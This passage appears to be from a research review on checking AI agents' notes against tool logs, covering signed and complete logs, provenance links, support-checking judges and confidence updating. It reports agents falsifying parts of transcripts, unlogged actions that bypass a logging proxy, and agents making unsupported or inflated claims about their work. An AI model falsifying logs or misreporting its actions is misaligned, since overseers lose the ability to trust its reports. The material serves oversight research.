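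For the note "the config file still holds the old key", the program finds no call that opened the file, so the log contradicts the label. The program has to search the tool outputs as well as the tool names, since a deployment script might have printed the file's contents. The log also has to be complete. In one of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of its records while moving them to new storage, and the right verdict on an approval that should be in them is "undecidable". If the maintenance agent's harness had lost an hour of its log, the call that opened the config file might have been in that hour.

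The program can confirm both error counts, so it can support the "errors fell" part of "errors fell because of the restart". The log has no entry about the cause, so the program can't use it to determine whether the restart was responsible. If the agent had tagged the claim as an inference, Basu's check would have passed it because both counts exist. It would also have passed "errors fell because traffic dropped". Choosing between the two explanations requires a support check and probably a traffic chart.

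### Signed logs with missing entries

A log is evidence only if the agent can't alter it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Signatures are one protection, but they don't seem to be common yet. Wang and colleagues surveyed logging and provenance systems and found that none of the descriptions mentioned signing or any other safeguard that would reveal changes.

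A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the log has an entry for every event. In Zhao's invented example, a company's policy requires a person to approve every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's signed log lists three such emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway, which handles all the company's outgoing email, shows four from the agent's account.

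Zhao also proves a general version of the point. Suppose the agent follows the policy in one history, and in another it also sends an unapproved email that it never records, so the two logs are identical. Any rule that reads only the log must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, which leaves only "undecidable". A separate record from the gateway can distinguish them. However, a single email in the records can be enough to contradict the company's claim if the list of approvals is complete and doesn't include that email.

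A single log entry is enough to support an agent's note that "I restarted the service", but "I changed nothing else" needs a complete log. A harness that runs every call comes close to providing one, though it can leave gaps. Maxwell warns that the proxy's log is complete only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, such as a command line that bypasses the proxy. Even when the harness logs the command line, a script that opens hundreds of files can appear as a single entry.

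Who keeps the log also matters. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a harness kept a log about itself, with entries linked cryptographically so that later edits would show. The linking exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

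### Limits of a complete log

Even a complete log records only what a tool returned, which may be false. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of tools that fail without reporting an error, includes a test task with a corrupted stock quote. A log would record the wrong price accurately, and its signature would be valid. The software in the study keeps the raw result and attaches a warning when the result breaks a rule about what the tool should return. A harness could use such rules to catch an impossible price, but probably not one that is wrong by a few per cent.

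The log also doesn't show whether a claim follows from a tool's output. If only an identifier links a claim to its receipt, an agent could cite the real receipt for the restart beside its claim about the config file. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, make this harder by tying each receipt to the exact words of the claim, the exact passage cited and the sequence of steps that produced the answer. When they swapped parts between valid receipts, their software caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. The software caught 99% of cases where a receipt was moved to a different claim, compared with 18% for an ordinary citation plus a separate log.

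In another test, Hu and colleagues' software rejected all 144 receipts they had damaged but accepted all 16 claims they had written to mislead it. Its basic test of support accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the cited passage, so "the restart failed at 14:02" would pass if the passage read "the restart succeeded at 14:02". They present this result as a reason to check support separately. A valid receipt can show that a passage existed and that the agent cited it, but not that the passage establishes the claim.

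The log also doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true. A tool that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time both report "success". A harness could estimate such rates if someone recorded how often the service was really running after a reported success. For NabaOS's trust levels, Basu reports that 98.7% of "Fully Verified" claims were correct, compared with 82.5% of "Partial" ones and 71.2% of "Ungrounded" ones. These rates depend partly on how many errors Basu planted, so they wouldn't carry over to real work. But they do show that a claim without a receipt can easily be true, so a missing receipt is a reason to check a note, not necessarily to delete it.

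### When a tool calls another model

A harness can confirm that a tool call took place, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that it shouldn't label the result "observed" when the tool itself calls a language model. In their example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the question to a second model and returns "High risk". The call and the output are real, but the second model hasn't measured anything. They call it semantic laundering when a poorly supported claim gains the status of an observation by passing through a trusted interface, although no step added evidence or a validated inference.

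Romanchuk and Bondar's solution is to sort tools into three classes. Observers read the state of the outside world, as a sensor or a database query does. Computations transform observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting or filtering them. Generators produce new claims, as language models do. In this scheme, the output of observers and computations can count as observations, but the output of generators never can, however capable the model.

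They also argue that without such classes, circular justification is inevitable, because one model's claim can gain its status from another model's claim. They acknowledge that this result assumes the harness treats all tool results alike and lets generated claims affect how much it trusts other claims. The paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often laundering happens or how much harm it does.

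Their argument is convincing about the source label. "High risk" came from another model, so its label should be "reported". The argument is less convincing about confidence, because they treat a generator's output as weak evidence in every case. In Naser's audit of citations, agreement between models was good evidence that a title was real, even though no model had looked anything up. Agreement from a second model can justify a higher confidence label without changing the source label, as long as the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes.

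The case is different when the tool quotes its evidence. Suppose a subagent opens the config file and reports, "The old key is still there. Line 12 reads 'key: A17'." This tool combines an observer with a generator. By Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, a step strengthens a claim if it adds a new observation, and opening the file added one. If the harness logged the subagent's file read, a program can compare the quotation with the stored output, character by character. That comparison is a computation in their sense, so a matching quotation should get the label "observed", even though a model selected it. "The old key is still there" should keep the label "reported" until someone confirms that A17 is the old key.

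If the harness has no record of the file read, their argument applies in full, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a citation. A genuine quotation can also mislead. The subagent might quote line 12 and leave out line 40, which replaces the key with a newer one. A note should therefore give the quotation's location, so that a later reader can open the file and read the rest.

The classes work better for parts of an output than for whole tools. Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code gives each tool a single class, but some search tools return a model-written summary followed by the text of web pages. Classing such a tool as an observer would let the summary count as an observation, and classing it as a generator would keep the page text from counting as one.

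A harness can apply any of this only if it can detect when a tool has called a model. Souza and colleagues' system records such calls by linking the tool call to the model's prompt and response. It is meant for agents in many kinds of workflow. In their test case, a workflow under development for a metal 3D printer, a tool uses GPT-4o to choose between print settings after a simulation and a scoring program have evaluated them. The log keeps the scores separate from the model's choice, so a harness could label the choice "reported" without input from the agent. The system records the link only if the tool's programmer routes the model call through it. When an outside service calls a model on its own servers, the log shows an ordinary request and response, and the harness has to rely on whatever the service discloses.

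## Linking each note to the evidence that supports it

Even with a complete log, labeling a sentence in a note correctly requires finding the log entries behind it and then judging whether they establish it. The log holds outputs, such as "success" at 14:02 or an error count of 25, and the sentences in a note paraphrase and combine those outputs. Three recent memory designs mostly deal with finding the entries.

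### Claims that must point to stored text

MemIR, the memory store that Jin and colleagues modelled on human source monitoring, serves assistants that hold long conversations with a user. It first splits a conversation into spans, short pieces of the original wording, and stores them unchanged. A model then picks out names, times and events to help with later searches. Next, the model writes a limited number of claims for each page of conversation, and each claim must cite one to three spans.

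When a question arrives, the software searches all this material and discards any span that has no claim linked to it. It then selects a handful of claims and gives only these claims and their linked spans to the answering model.

If S is the set of stored spans and sup(x) is the set that claim x cites, the rule is

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S.

A program can enforce this rule without understanding the claim, because it only has to check that the list isn't empty and that every span on it exists. The rule ensures that a later reader has some original text to open, but that text may not support the claim, because a model wrote the claim and chose the spans.

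The instructions for writing claims can also remove information needed to label a claim's source. They tell the model to avoid claims in which someone "said" or "asked" something, and to write the underlying fact instead. If an operator wrote "the key hasn't changed", MemIR would tend to store that sentence as a plain fact. A reader would have to open the cited span to see that the right label is "reported".

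On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MemIR averaged 48 points out of 100, and the best of five other systems averaged 41. On another benchmark, LoCoMo, a model graded MemIR's answers as the best on three of four types of question, but not on questions that combine several facts. These scores measure answers, so they don't show how many claims had supporting spans. On BEAM-100K questions where the right response was to decline, MemIR scored only 37.5, even though its answering model is told to reply "insufficient evidence" in such cases. This suggests that links alone don't prevent unsupported answers.

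### Citations limited to what the agent opened

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) controls citations later, when the agent answers a question. The system stores a user's history as a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects to those events, and a collection of lasting facts about the user. It searches all three stores at once. Each search opens the items that look relevant and writes a partial answer with citations, and a final step merges the answers.

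Zhu and Wu call an answer "citation-locked" if the search opened every item the answer cites and every claim has support in at least one cited item. The interface enforces the first condition by letting the model cite only items that the search opened. It can't enforce the second, which requires judgement. Their conclusion that fabrication is "structurally excluded" is therefore too strong. Their rule would stop the maintenance agent from citing a config file it never opened, but the agent could still open the file, misread which key is active, and cite the file for a false claim.

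The second condition also fits combined claims poorly. No single item supports "errors fell from 40 to 25", because one reading gives 40 and the other gives 25. Taken literally, the definition would exclude this claim even if it is correct. Splitting it into two claims, one for each number, would satisfy the definition but leave the comparison unchecked.

The cited item may itself be a model's summary. A model writes the timeline's events, and the search opens the original conversation only when an event lacks detail. An answer can therefore cite an event accurately even if the event misstates the conversation. Zhu and Wu intend the store of lasting facts to be safer, because fixed rules copy the facts from notes the user curated. But elsewhere in the paper they describe a model extracting those facts, so it's unclear how much safer the store is.

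The system correctly answered 95.6% of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations. That is about four more questions than the best earlier result, a gain of less than one percentage point. Like MemIR's scores, this result measures the accuracy of the answers.

### A ledger that no model writes

In *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents answer questions about public data from four American cities, such as which districts had the largest change in water and sewer requests. After each tool call, a program, rather than the model, adds entries to a ledger. Each entry gives a claim and its value, the file and field it came from, the area and period it covers, the earlier entries it depends on, its status and the step number. Entries from failed calls get the status "rejected" and can't support anything. If two equally strong entries for the same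 area and period disagree, the program marks a conflict instead of choosing between them.

For the maintenance agent, such a ledger could record an error count of 25 for the web service at 14:10, along with the step that produced it. If the agent then had a program subtract one reading from another, the ledger could record the difference and list both readings as its parents, so the combined claim would have its own source.

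Wu and colleagues compared the ledger entries from two models' runs with the tool results, and nearly all matched. The only errors were in three of the 1,429 file reads recorded for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the program had recorded a file listing as a file read. So a program's records can also overstate what an agent did, although these errors were rare and the developers could find and correct them.

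The agents' answers were much less accurate than the ledger. With the ledger, DeepSeek's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.35 out of 1, but only 0.5% of its answers were entirely correct, and 262 of the 400 tasks involved a computation error. Average scores rose for all nine models tested. The strongest, GPT-5.6-terra, scored 0.56 with the ledger, but its gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. An accurate record of the inputs doesn't correct mistakes the model makes in choosing what to compute or in writing the answer.

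The approach also depends on tools that return structured data. A program can copy a number from a field named "error count", but it can't reliably turn an operator's email into a properly qualified claim. A model has to write that claim, and then someone has to check it against the email.

### How accurate support checks are

Quotations and numbers are easy to check because a program can compare them with the stored output. Checking a paraphrase requires interpreting the sentence, usually with another language model.

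Two judges from earlier sections give a rough idea of the accuracy to expect. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that about 3% of the claims their detector passed in coding agents' reports were unfaithful. The figure was about 9% when the same model was given a plain request instead of the detector's checklist.

Jev, the judge that Min and Chen used to prune summaries, often rejected entries that did have a source. For labels, this error does less damage than accepting an unsupported note, because it only leads someone to recheck a sound note unnecessarily. When an unsupported note passes the check, its label discourages anyone from looking again.

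These overall rates don't show which claims a judge gets wrong. A judge that only counts shared words, like Hu and colleagues' basic test, can pass a claim that contradicts its source. A language model used as the judge should catch the contradiction, but it may accept a paraphrase that claims slightly more than the source, such as "the service is running" when the source shows only that a restart command returned "success".

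Partial support is harder to catch, because a judge that looks only for some connection to the evidence will pass "errors fell because of the restart". A judge that sees one passage at a time also can't confirm that errors fell from 40 to 25 if the two readings are in different passages. If it sees both, it must still check whether they cover the same service and the same length of time.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that could show when evidence only partly supports a claim. One model call rewrites an agent's work as a set of linked claims, and another lists the conditions that would together establish each claim. A third tries to describe a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false. For the claim about the restart, the conditions might be that the restart happened at 14:02 and that the error count was lower afterwards.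 The third call might then produce a case in which traffic also dropped at 14:02. The list then needs another condition, such as steady traffic, or the claim stays "unverified".

Further model calls propose a check for each condition, run it and review the result. A fixed program then determines the verdict, and it never counts a crashed check as support. A step in the agent's argument can't be rated higher than the weakest claim it depends on, just as a source label has to match the least supported part of its sentence.

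Sun and colleagues tested how well their system could choose among five attempts at the same command-line task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the system ranked a passing attempt first 30 times. A simpler method, in which the same model scored the attempts from their transcripts, did so 24 times. This gap may overstate the new system's advantage, because the system can leave attempts tied for first place, and a task counted as solved if any tied attempt had passed. By that rule, a verifier that gave all five attempts the same verdict would score 36 out of 36. The test also concerns whole tasks, so it doesn't show how often the system would be right about one sentence in a note.

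### Whether the writer should be the judge

A judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose 10 of 100 notes lack support. A judge that misses 13% of these at random lets one or two through. If it shares the misreading that produced five of them, it lets through at least those five, however accurate it is on the rest. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this overlap, and Sun and colleagues cite studies in which models preferred their own output.

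The direct evidence is mixed. In Min and Chen's experiments, Jev was a better filter than the model that wrote the summary in three of four settings. But Jev is designed only to answer yes-or-no questions, so its advantage may come from that rather than from being a different model.

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own attempts. A published method that scored them using the model's token probabilities chose a passing attempt on about 28 of the 36 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same attempts in words and chose a passing one on 24. Using a different model as the judge therefore isn't always an improvement, although the two methods differ in more than the choice of model, so this doesn't show that self-judging is better. GPT-5.6 Luna was also the model used to get the score of 30, so most of the gain there came from the procedure or from the generous treatment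 of ties.

The judge's input may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears in their own turn, so a harness should at least run the check in a fresh call that contains the claim and the cited output, but not the writer's reasoning or proposed label. Sun and colleagues similarly withhold the agent's account of its work from the call that works out what the task requires, so the agent can't lower the standard. Adding a second model makes sense for notes where a mistake would be serious, mainly because it may misread different things.

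### Confidence computed from evidence

A support check produces a verdict, not a probability. A program can calculate a confidence label and update it as evidence arrives, instead of relying on the percentage a model states.

*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule of this kind. Its memory system stores facts separately from the agent's opinions, and each opinion has a confidence between 0 and 1. When a related fact arrives, a model classifies it as reinforcing, weakening, contradicting or having no bearing on the opinion. A program then raises the confidence by a fixed step for reinforcement, lowers it by one step for weakening, and lowers it by two for contradiction.

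In the paper's example, the opinion that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science starts with a confidence of 0.70. A fact about Python's large set of AI tools raises it to 0.85, and later facts about rival languages lower it to 0.55. A step of 0.15 reproduces both changes if the later facts count as one contradiction, which lowers confidence by two steps.

The model can't alter the arithmetic, but it supplies most of the inputs. It sets the starting value and interprets each new fact by assigning it to a category, so a casual remark moves the number as far as a decisive test if both are put in the same category. Latimer and colleagues describe the result as strength of conviction, and the rule doesn't ensure that a score of 0.85 corresponds to being right 85% of the time.

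Counting outcomes gives a number with a clearer meaning. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, represent the value of a memory with a Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain a success rate is. Starting with no evidence, *s* successes and *f* failures give an estimated rate of

(1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f).

They contrast a memory that succeeded in its only attempt with another that succeeded in 97 of 100. The first has the higher raw success rate, 100% against 97%, but the formula gives it 67% and the second 96%. The uncertainty differs even more, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points for the first and 2 for the second.

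Their system uses a small model, trained on outcomes, to predict the two parameters of the distribution from the current task and the text of the memory, rather than keeping this tally directly. To find out which memories helped, the system repeats each task with one memory left out at a time. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it averaged 53.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative. But the system estimates whether a memory will help with a task, not whether it is true, and a true note may mislead on a given task where a false one does no harm. The method also requires repeating tasks, which is practical for an exam question but not for restarting a live service.

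A plain tally would work better for the maintenance agent. Suppose 20 restarts have returned "success", and someone checked after each one whether the service was running. If it was running 18 times, the estimate for the next restart is 19 ÷ 22, or 86%. If the next check finds the service down, the estimate falls to 19 ÷ 23, or 83%. The harness can write this number on a note without querying the model. However, the number applies to restarts in general, so lower confidence may be justified when the model has just read an unusual error message.

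### Counting one source several times

These updates assume that every piece of evidence is new, but an agent's notes often repeat each other. A single operator message can appear in a saved note, two compaction summaries and a subagent's report.

Suppose the operator writes that the config file still holds the old key, and that operators are right about such things 80% of the time, whichever answer they give. If the agent starts at 50%, the message multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and raises the probability to 80%. If a program counts the message five times, it multiplies the odds by 4 each time and reaches 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, without any new evidence. The other two rules also inflate the probability.

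| Updating rule | Starting value | Source counted once | Same source counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step of 0.15 | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Tally of outcomes | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| Odds, for a source that is right 80% of the time | 50% | 80% | 99.9% |

With a fixed step, the second copy is already enough to reach 100%.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, give a rule to avoid counting one source several times. Each record lists the records it came from, and a program follows those links back to records that didn't come from any others. Five summaries of one message all lead back to that message, so they count as one source. Alpay and Alpay point out that separate sources can still be related, as when two operators have read the same outdated page, and that a missing link can hide a shared origin.

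A harness can reduce the second problem because it can track which notes and outputs were in the context when the model wrote a new note. It could list all of them as possible parents of the new note. This would treat some independent notes as related, but the error would make the computed confidence too low rather than too high.

A model that is shown the links may still fail to discount the copies. Alpay and Alpay tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 32 invented cases, asking each question twice with the answer options in a different order. Each case had an original record and up to five copies of a summary that contradicted it, all labelled as summaries of that record. The model got 45 of 64 answers right without a summary, 34 with one copy and 32 with five, which is what guessing would achieve. Most of the drop came with the first copy, so the test is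 more informative about whether the model uses the labels than about double counting. The evidence is also weak, because even without a summary, the model changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases when the options were reordered. When a program removed the summaries before the model saw them, the score stayed at 45.

### Who can fill in each field

The table lists what a full record of "errors fell because of the restart" could contain. The harness can fill in the fields that describe tool calls, but a model, a separate check or a person has to fill in the rest.

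| Field | Content for this note | Who can fill it reliably | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 and 14:10 | Harness | It timestamps each call, while a model can miscopy a time |
| Tool | Restart command, monitoring tool | Harness | It runs the calls |
| Raw output | "Success", 40 errors, 25 errors | Harness | It can save each output before the model reads it |
| Claim | Errors fell because of the restart | Nobody without a check; the model drafts it | Programs can't summarise varied outputs, and models sometimes add things the outputs don't contain |
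| Source label | Inferred | Harness, together with a support check | The log can refute "observed" when there was no call, but telling an inference from an observation takes judgement |
| Support | Both counts confirmed, cause not established | A program for numbers and quotations, a judge in a fresh call for the rest | Exact comparison is reliable, while judges still miss some unsupported claims |
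| Confidence | Blank until someone has checked similar notes | A program that counts checked outcomes, each source once | A tally reflects how often such notes were right, while a model's own number is often too high |
| Scope | This web service, 14:02 to 14:10 | Harness for systems, files and times; the person concerned for permissions | Tool calls usually identify what they covered, but models tend to widen what people said |
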